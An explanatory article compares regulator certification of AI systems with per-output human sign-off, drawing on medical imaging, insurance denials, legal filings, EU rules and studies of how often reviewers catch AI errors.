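# Certifying an AI system once or signing off each of its outputs

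## Approving a system and approving a single output

System certification and per-output sign-off are two ways of controlling the work of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In system certification, a body other than the user examines the whole system before anyone relies on it, and its approval covers every output the system will produce within a stated use. In per-output sign-off, a rule requires a named, qualified person to review each output and take responsibility for it before it takes effect. Medicine, where regulators approve devices and doctors sign reports, has the fullest rules for both. Law, insurance, aviation and drug manufacture face similar choices. The choice is hard because makers keep updating their models, and approval of one version is weak evidence about the next.

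### One X-ray reader, three arrangements

ChestLink, software from the company Oxipit, examines chest X-rays and writes the reports that go to patients' doctors. In March 2022 it received the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes it as reporting without the involvement of a radiologist. According to Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?*, ChestLink reports alone only where it finds, with high confidence, no abnormality, and radiologists report the rest. Oxipit estimates that the software can take over 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting. Each installation begins with a run over the customer's own past X-rays and reports, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many normal X-rays the software could have handled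 with enough certainty.

Now suppose that no regulator has approved the software, but a radiologist looks at every X-ray, corrects the draft and signs it. Companies are developing drafting tools that would suit this arrangement. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes Aidoc's First Read, which generates preliminary report text from a chest X-ray and has received breakthrough designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company statement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for another drafting tool in November. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale, so the arrangement is easiest to picture with a tool that a hospital has built for itself.

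The remaining arrangement combines approval of the system with sign-off on each output. In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software from DeepHealth. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the software detects suspected abnormalities and marks where they are. A radiologist still reads the image and signs the report.

| | System certification | Per-output sign-off |
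|---|---|---|
| What someone approves | The software, for a stated use | One report on one patient |
| When | Before sale, and again after some changes | Every time, before the report takes effect |
| Who approves | A regulator or another outside body | The radiologist who reads the X-ray |
| Who chiefly answers for a missed tumour | The manufacturer | The radiologist who signed |

The bottom row is a simplification. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) places the legal duty to meet device requirements, including monitoring the product after sale, on the manufacturer. It adds that manufacturers may in practice depend on hospitals to collect much of the monitoring data, so the hospital has work to do even when reports go unread. Where both checks apply, the manufacturer answers for the software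 and the radiologist for the report.

The FDA does not use the word "certification" for devices. It issues no registration certificates to device makers, and it warns consumers that sellers may use phrases such as "FDA certified" to mislead them.

### Which check to drop

Most AI medical devices on sale today are subject to both checks. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, reports that the FDA has authorized about 1,450 since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. A typical device marks, measures or sorts something for a clinician, who then makes the decision. The FDA calls this assistive AI in its glossary and treats it as one end of a spectrum. At the other end is autonomous AI, and the FDA's example is software that identifies normal X-rays and reports them without a radiologist.

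ChestLink drops the clinician's signature for one part of the work, whereas some American policies and proposals reduce the regulator's check and keep the clinician's. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, provided, among other conditions, that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials had considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from the usual notification before sale.

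Each check has a weakness that the other partly covers. A regulator's review covers a very large number of outputs with one careful test, but the test describes only the version tested. A radiologist's review catches errors from whatever version is running, and can take account of things the software never received, such as what the patient said that morning. But it takes a professional's time on every case, and it works only if the professional is really checking. People tend to accept a machine's output even when their own judgement would have rejected it, which researchers call automation bias.

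### Three routes to the US market

An application to sell a device in the United States is a marketing submission, and the FDA has three main kinds:

- In a 510(k), the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market, and the FDA *clears* it.
- In a De Novo request, the maker of a new type of low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate shows that its benefits outweigh its risks under suitable controls, and the FDA *grants* the request.
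- In a premarket approval application (PMA), the maker of a high-risk device, such as a mechanical heart valve, supplies independent evidence that it is safe and effective, and the FDA *approves* it.

News reports often call all three "approval". The difference matters for AI because most AI devices came through the 510(k) route. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the agency examines safety and performance data in this route, but judges the new product by whether it matches an older one, called the predicate. A device that enters through De Novo can serve as the predicate for later 510(k) submissions, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*.

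All three take time. According to FDA's *Device Approvals and Clearances*, a company must submit a 510(k) at least 90 days before marketing its device. The agency aims to decide De Novo requests within 150 review days, not counting days spent waiting for the maker to supply more information. A company that retrained its model every month and needed a new 510(k) each time would always have about three submissions open.

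### What an approval measures

The basic measures for software that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal are sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays it flags, and specificity, the share of normal X-rays it passes as normal. Both are measured against a reference standard, the best available judgement of the right answer. In a Danish test of ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients, reported by AuntMinnie, two thoracic radiologists supplied the reference and a third settled their disagreements, all without seeing the software's results.

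Some invented numbers show how the measures bear on unread reports. Of 1,000 X-rays at an outpatient clinic, 300 are abnormal. The software has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 30%, which sounds poor but suits a cautious tool that speaks up only about the clearest normals. It passes 210 of the 700 normal X-rays and wrongly passes 3 of the 300 abnormal ones. So 213 reports go out unread, and 3 of them, or 1.4%, are wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of X-rays that are abnormal, then

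share of unread reports that are wrong = *p*(1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

In an emergency department where 600 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, passes 120 normal X-rays and 6 abnormal ones. The error rate among unread reports more than triples to 4.8%, although the software is unchanged.

Regulators approve a device for an intended use, meaning a particular purpose, group of patients and setting, partly because a test in outpatient clinics may not show how the device performs elsewhere. For premarket approval (PMA), the FDA requires a device to be safe and effective "for its intended use or uses".

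The software in the example is a locked model, which the FDA defines as one that provides the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. Its maker can still release a new version, but that version is a different locked model. Generative models, which produce text or images, fit this definition badly because many of them word their answers differently on each run even when their parameters have not changed. IMDRF advises manufacturers to find monitoring methods that can tell this ordinary variation from a real decline in performance.

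Locking a model does not prevent drift, which is a change in a system's accuracy over time caused by changes in the cases, the setting or the model. The FDA's glossary defines the narrower term "data drift" as a change in the inputs a deployed model receives. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or its patients may grow older, so that the images no longer resemble the training data. Changes in how clinicians treat patients can have the same effect.

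Sign-off offers some protection beyond the errors it stops, because radiologists who correct the software leave a record of disagreements. IMDRF suggests that a manufacturer investigate when clinicians often override a device, even if its automatic monitoring shows nothing wrong. Once reports go out without a radiologist reading them, that record stops, and somebody has to pay for another way of finding the errors.

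### Five kinds of change

Drift can undermine an approval even when no one changes the software, and deliberate changes can undermine it too. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device "at a point in time" and expects it to stay largely the same, whereas makers expect to change AI devices throughout their lives. A change after sale generally requires a follow-on submission, such as a new 510(k) or a supplement to a PMA. How far the original evidence still applies depends on what changed and who changed it.

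In planned retraining, the maker trains the model again on more or newer data and releases a new version. For the X-ray reader, this might mean adding images from a new scanner. The maker chooses when to retrain and can test the new version against the old one on the same X-rays before anyone uses it. Planned retraining is well suited to a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a document that sets out future changes and the tests each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, so that these changes need no new submission.

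**Adaptation to one site** means that the maker adjusts the product for a particular hospital. IMDRF distinguishes two ways to do this. In customization, the installer chooses among settings that the maker has already validated, such as how certain the software must be before it passes an X-ray as normal. In localization, the maker retrains the model on the hospital's own data. Localization is harder to regulate because fifty hospitals may end up with fifty models under one product name, each with its own sensitivity and specificity. The maker then needs careful version records to trace a failure to its cause or return a site to an earlier version.

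A model that keeps learning in use is no longer locked, and there may be no separate release for anyone to test. The FDA stresses that such a model follows a defined learning process, which a regulator can at least examine in advance. IMDRF points to feedback loops as a particular danger. If ChestLink's successor learned from a hospital's archive, and the archive included reports that it had written and nobody had read, it would learn from its own mistakes as if they were correct. Someone could also deliberately feed it corrupted data, and the resulting decline in performance could be mistaken for ordinary drift.

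A maker may offer unchanged software for a new use, such as other patients, another disease or another role. The FDA lists a new intended use as one of the grounds for finding a device not substantially equivalent to its predicate, which means it cannot be cleared through the 510(k) route. Removing the radiologist is an example of a new use. Clearance to mark suspicious areas for a radiologist does not show that the software can report alone, however good its sensitivity. Similarly, IMDRF says that an acceptable error rate depends on whether a later step in the workflow can catch the errors and whether action follows automatically.

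Some products are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks and that often comes from another company. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes DeepHealth's reader as reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products derived from one. An outside supplier may replace its foundation model for reasons unrelated to chest X-rays, and the device maker does not control when. IMDRF lists the resulting loss of performance as a risk and tells manufacturers to check a supplier's version history, update schedule and support commitments before building on its model. Unlike planned retraining, a supplier's swap can reach patients before the company that holds the approval has tested the new model, unless its contract or software lets it stay on the old one.

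## What a professional's signature does and what the law asks of it

A supplier can replace an AI model overnight, but a radiologist still has to sign the next morning's reports. How much that protects patients depends on what the signature is for. Its purposes can include catching errors, establishing who is responsible, giving the patient someone to appeal to, and keeping the decision with a licensed person.

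### Four jobs

The obvious purpose of requiring a professional's signature is to catch errors. A radiologist who looks at the X-ray before signing may notice a tumour that the drafting software missed, although reviewers in experiments miss many of a machine's mistakes.

A signature also establishes who is responsible. The patient, the hospital and a court all know who has to explain the report, and the signer, knowing this too, may take more care. A signature can do this without anyone inspecting every item. In European drug manufacture, a named person certifies each batch of a medicine, though nobody examines every tablet.

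A signature gives the person affected someone to argue with. In Arizona, a health insurer's medical director who refuses a treatment must sign the written denial, which has to explain the refusal, according to a bill summary from the Arizona Legislature (2025). An algorithm's score alone would give the patient little to dispute. The patient can challenge the denial through an expedited review, an initial appeal and an external independent review, according to the Arizona House of Representatives.

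Some people also think certain decisions belong to licensed professionals, no matter how good the machine is. Tina Orwall, who sponsored a 2026 Washington State law on insurance denials, argued that only physicians should deny care "because they've taken an oath to do no harm" (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). Her argument does not depend on accuracy, so no accuracy test could answer it.

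A more accurate model weakens the case for signing off each output to catch errors, but not the case for making someone responsible for the output. If X-ray software made fewer mistakes than radiologists, patients would still need someone to answer for its reports. That could be a named hospital manager with an appeals office, which would cost far less than having a radiologist read every image. A doctor who signs without looking takes responsibility but catches no errors, yet the hospital can still present the signature as proof of a check.

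### When a review can catch errors

The argument for sign-off as a safeguard against errors has four premises: the signer is competent to judge the output, has information that did not come from the machine, has time to use it, and is allowed to refuse to sign. If all four hold, the signer can catch some errors from any version of the system, including one that no regulator has tested.

**Competence** is harder to secure than a licence. A dermatologist is a licensed physician but a poor judge of whether a patient needs heart surgery. The harder case is a model that outperforms the signer, because the signer then has to recognise the machine's few mistakes without "correcting" too many of its right answers. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the signer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that the signer wrongly changes. Then

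error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

and review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. Suppose the software errs in 2% of reports and the radiologist corrects half of those errors. Review then lowers the error rate only if the radiologist spoils fewer than about 1 in 100 of the correct reports. If a new version errs in 0.2% of reports, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,000.

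**Independent information** is easy to get for a radiologist, who has the X-ray, and for a lawyer, who can look up a cited case. A doctor at an insurance company may have only the software's summary of a long medical record and its recommendation to refuse coverage. If the summary omits an earlier treatment that failed, the doctor has nothing to check it against.

A professional can spend almost no **time** on each decision. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for routine tests and takes place after the patient has had the care.

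**Freedom to refuse** depends on the signer's employer. Ross and Herman (2023), in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told case managers to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. But an employee with that target can rarely disagree with the algorithm, however competent and well informed they are.

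### Who may read a mammogram

The *Quality standards* section of the US federal regulations (eCFR) requires every mammography report to include "the name of the interpreting physician who interpreted the mammogram". Another section defines an interpreting physician as "a licensed physician who interprets mammograms" and meets the training requirements. Software therefore cannot be the only reader of a US mammogram, however accurate it is.

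The physician needs either specialty certification or at least three months of formal training, plus 60 hours of mammography education. Most physicians must also have read 240 examinations under supervision in the preceding six months. After that, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every 24 months. A physician who reads fewer must read under supervision again before working alone.

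The regulation also requires eight hours of training before a physician works alone with a new imaging technology. That requirement applies to new ways of making the image, so a new version of the software that marks suspicious areas does not trigger it. The regulation guarantees "adequate time" to the staff who run quality assurance but sets no minimum time for reading a mammogram.

### Software that a clinician can check

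The 21st Century Cures Act's exemption for some decision-support software in effect lets a clinician's judgement replace the regulator's review. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the exemption's four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a professional's decision without dictating it. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them.

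To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also flag any of the patient's data that are missing or unexpected. These recommendations suit software that matches a patient to a published guideline, since a doctor can read the guideline. They suit a large neural network less well, because validation results show how often the network is right but not why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

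The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions from oversight, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its recommendations and automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt, but not if it predicts an event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit from one condition for exemption to another without settling which decisions count as time-critical.

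Under the guidance, the FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis, for the radiologist to revise and finalize. Software that itself finds the abnormalities in the image is a device. In the first case, the radiologist has examined the image before the software writes anything, so the independent information already exists.

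Software that meets all four conditions can change as often as its maker likes without an FDA submission, which leaves the clinician as the main check on each new version. Yet the legal test concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, and does not require evidence that clinicians actually do it.

### Insurance denials

US health insurers pay for some treatments only if they have agreed to them in advance, which is called prior authorization. State legislators have used sign-off requirements to control AI in these decisions. California acted early, passing SB 1120 in 2024. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), a software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed professional "competent to evaluate the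 specific clinical issues" may decide what is medically necessary.

RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed such laws in 2026 and more than a dozen with rules in total. The wording varies in ways that matter:

- Washington's law, in force since June 2026, lets algorithms approve requests, but they "may not be used without human review to deny care". The text is in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026).
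- Nebraska forbids an insurer to use AI output as the sole basis for judging medical necessity when it denies, delays or modifies care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).
- Arizona's law does not mention AI. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), the medical director must review each denial, apply "independent medical judgment" and never base the refusal only on what someone or something else has recommended. An earlier draft would have banned AI denials outright.

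A ban on using AI as the *sole* basis for a decision is the weakest of these, because an insurer can argue that one click by a doctor satisfies it. Arizona's wording directly covers rubber-stamping, whether the recommendation comes from an AI or a junior colleague. But neither Arizona nor Washington sets a minimum review time, and Washington insurers must decide urgent electronic requests within one day.

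Washington treats approvals and denials differently because of who bears the mistake. A wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, whereas a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated. The pattern is reversed for ChestLink, software that reports chest X-rays on its own only when it finds nothing wrong, because the patient bears any mistake in those reports.

These laws also differ in how much they help a patient who wants to appeal. Washington insurers must tell both the patient and the requesting provider the credentials and specialties of the clinician who oversaw a denial, but they need not give the clinician's name. In Iowa, the provider receives a statement of the reviewer's qualifications but the patient does not, according to the National Law Review.

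Several states also impose some controls on the system itself. Washington requires insurers to review their AI's performance periodically and to open their policies on its use to audit. Maryland now requires quarterly reports of adverse decisions and lets its insurance commissioner investigate significant increases in denials. Such reports could reveal a pattern of reflexive denials that would not be visible in any single signed denial.

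### Translations and court papers

Under US health rules, whether a machine translation needs sign-off depends on the stakes. The eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* lets health programmes use machine translation, but the output "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" when the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve the translation system. The translator can check the output independently against the original text.

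Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (reproduced by Counsel Stack), a lawyer who presents a paper to a US federal court certifies its contents after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Under an older version, a signature certified that the signer had read the paper. The Supreme Court applied that version in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991, published by Justia). Business Guides, a publisher of trade directories, had accused a competitor of copying ten listings in which it had planted errors. A law clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten contained no error. The Court upheld sanctions against the company for signing without a reasonable inquiry.

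Rule 11 requires a reasonable amount of checking, and the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory ethics opinion from July 2024, addresses how much is reasonable for generative AI. It allows "less independent verification or review" of a tool designed for legal work, particularly when the lawyer's past experience gives good reason to rely on it. A lawyer using such a tool to summarize many contracts may test it on a few and, if those summaries are accurate, need not read the rest of the contracts.

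In effect, the lawyer certifies the tool privately and extends that approval to later outputs. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that the approval may already be out of date. A vendor can change the model, the search system behind it or a setting between the test and the real work. The opinion itself calls these tools "a rapidly moving target". The article would accept a test on a subset only if it is recent and uses the actual tool and documents. That handles updates better than the opinion does, though a lawyer who cannot see when the vendor changes the model will struggle to tell whether a test is recent enough.

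### European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mostly governs design, though it is often described as requiring a human in the loop. Makers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article generally requires human confirmation of each result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, with at least two competent people confirming it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

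Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorization and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

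In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, neither company would have owed the woman the protections of Article 22. European data protection authorities had already taken a similar view of reviewers in their 2018 guidelines, under which someone who routinely applies a machine's result without any real influence over it does not count as human involvement. An insurer whose doctors spend a second on each case would have trouble meeting that standard.

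### Who pays when a signed output is wrong

A patient harmed by a missed tumour can sue the radiologist for malpractice or the software's maker under product liability. Malpractice requires fault, so the patient must show that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused the harm. If the miss was excusable, the patient may get no compensation. Under product liability, the patient must show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

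In the United States, system approval can limit the maker's liability. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law bars many state-law claims over the safety of a device with premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused similar protection to a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review concerned equivalence to an existing device more than safety. Most AI devices took the 510(k) route, so their makers remain more exposed to these claims.

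The EU's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, expressly counts software as a product and covers products that makers place on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the previous directive, from 1985, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went on sale. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software or an update within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Updates by others count as within the maker's control if the maker authorized or consented to them. A device company that lets a supplier replace the foundation model inside its product is therefore liable if the replacement makes the product defective.

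The directive also prevents the maker from reducing what it owes the patient because someone else also made a mistake. If defective software hid a tumour and the radiologist carelessly signed the report, the maker still owes the patient full compensation, although it may seek a contribution from the radiologist or hospital.

### The signer as a crumple zone

Holding the signer responsible can protect the wrong party. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator instead protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame for a failure, even after having little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice disrupted the speed readings, and the pilots,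 suddenly in charge of a confusing situation, stalled the aircraft.

A later case partly fits this pattern. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone, so there was reason to blame the driver. But Uber had designed a job in which one person watched a car that almost never needed help.

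Those who defend the signature reply that someone must answer for harm. Without a signer, a patient may face a manufacturer that blames the hospital's scanner, a hospital that blames the software and a supplier with no contract with either. That is a good reason to name someone in advance, but not necessarily the reviewer. The reviewer is a fair choice when the four conditions for a real review hold. If the employer allows only a second per case, or the model changes without notice, it is fairer to blame whoever made that choice.

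Courts can draw this distinction afterwards. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief in a Delaware federal court that cited legal authorities invented by AI. The local counsel, one of the three lawyers involved, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two.

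## How often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

The lawyers in the Delaware case let through citations that anyone could have looked up. Sign-off is little protection if most errors get past the signer, so it matters whether these lawyers were unusual. Researchers usually test this by planting mistakes in a machine's output and counting how many the reviewers miss, and the reviewers they have tested are mostly doctors.

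### Doctors with faulty drafts

Some American doctors now answer patients' online messages by editing a draft written by a language model. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch mistakes in such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington worked through 18 messages with drafts, and four of the drafts contained an error or a harmful omission. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

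Not all the faults were subtle. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccines, a failure to recognize signs of a possible blood clot, and a draft that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the ketoacidosis error. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and one doctor corrected all four.

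Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, with some reason, since 14 of the 18 were fine. Biro's team suggested that the doctors missed errors partly because people become less vigilant as a machine becomes more reliable. If so, improving a model will also make reviewers more likely to miss its remaining errors. But the exercise involved no real patients. It also had no comparison group writing replies from scratch, so it does not show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made on their own.

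Training doctors to be wary of AI does not seem to be enough for them to reliably catch its mistakes. All 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors given unaltered suggestions. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 23 percentage points.

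The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. But it gives an idea of what a hospital would lose if a sound model began making such errors and its doctors kept consulting it.

### Radiologists and missed cancers

The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because no AI was involved,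 the experiment measured how far people defer to advice they believe comes from AI.

Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published a smaller study of a commercial product in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged a set of mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with the software's marks on the images. The analysis covered 60 of the cases. Where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. Where it had marked something harmless, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

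A mark gives the reader a spot to check and dismiss. When the software marks nothing, the reader has to decide unprompted where to look, and the eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly less searching in the cancers that the software had missed. This weakens the case for having radiologists double-check the normal reports that ChestLink sends out by itself, because they would be looking for the kind of error that the Nottingham readers handled worst. The estimate is rough, since it rests on 14 missed cancers and one company's software, the AI round always came second, and the readers had little experience of working with AI, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

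Radiologists were less likely to be misled when the software gave a definite wrong answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, where Filippo Pesapane's team altered 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible. Six radiologists who saw the rating before deciding followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases.

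### Where people and machines did better together

Reviewers who accept some wrong advice can still do better overall if the advice is usually right. Readers in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* followed the software in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in 76% of its false alarms, so they caught fewer than a third of its mistakes. But the software was wrong in only 12% of cases, and with its help the readers' AUC rose from 68.9% to 90.0%. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a reader rates a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%.) They also read each image 17 seconds faster on average.

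In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists diagnosed 500 brain MRI cases alone and then with suggestions from the language model DeepSeek-R1. After seeing the suggestions, they changed 128 diagnoses, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse, which raised the share of correct diagnoses from about 77% to 93%. Junior radiologists changed their diagnoses more often than senior ones, and most of their changes were right.

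When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, but someone must still check that the claim meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026) compared reviewers working alone, an AI assistant working alone, and reviewers using the assistant. Reviewers working alone did worse than the assistant on every requirement. Reviewers using the assistant caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations, and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements.

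When reviewers disagree with the machine, they tend to be right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* looked at X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists disagreed with the software, and they were right in 76. That figure somewhat overstates how well reviewers catch mistakes, because it leaves out every software error they accepted.

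People may check a machine more sceptically than a colleague. In breast screening with double reading, a second radiologist reads each mammogram after the first. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from an AI rather than a human. Double reading with AI was still less accurate overall, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the software had a lower specificity than the human first readers at the threshold the researchers chose.

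### The Swedish screening trial

The case sets in these experiments often contain far more disease, or far more AI errors, than a clinic would see. The MASAI trial, by contrast, ran inside an ordinary Swedish screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its full results in January. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of two ways of reading a mammogram. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, AI assigned each scan to either one radiologist or two, and helped them detect cancers.

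Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the standard group, with a specificity of 98.5% in both (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include cancers that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93 (HealthDay, 2026). This showed that screening with AI was no worse, but the difference was too small to show that it prevented interval cancers. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

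The trial is the strongest evidence for combining human review with AI, since its data come from real patients over several years. But it had no group in which the software read alone, so nobody can say how much the radiologist added on scans that only one person read. The trial supports removing a signature as much as keeping one, because scans that used to need two readers often needed only one.

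The trial's interval cancer results were published more than three years after the last woman enrolled. A company that updated its model every month would have released over 30 versions in that time.

### When review does more harm than good

Suppose that reviewers correct half of a machine's errors and wrongly change 1.5% of its correct outputs. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, they fix 50 errors in every 1,000 outputs and add 13 or 14 new ones, so the error rate falls to 6.35%. If the supplier then releases a model that is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewers fix 10 errors in every 1,000 outputs and add nearly 15. The error rate rises to 2.47%, so the hospital would have fewer errors without the review.

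Review stops helping when the errors that reviewers add equal the errors that they fix. If *c* is again the share of errors corrected and *s* the share of correct outputs spoiled, the break-even error rate is

*e* = *s* ÷ (*c* + *s*)

With these rates the break-even point is about 2.9%. The experiments suggest that correcting half of the errors is, if anything, a generous assumption:

| What people reviewed | The machine's mistakes | Share that reviewers stopped |
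|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to patients | Errors and omissions in 4 of 18 drafts | 33% |
| Mammograms with the software's marks | Missed cancers | 39% (they found 71% of these cancers unaided) |
| Mammograms with a suggested rating | Ratings that were one category off | 64% |
| Fetal ultrasound images | Missed abnormalities | 30% |
| Fetal ultrasound images | False alarms | 24% |

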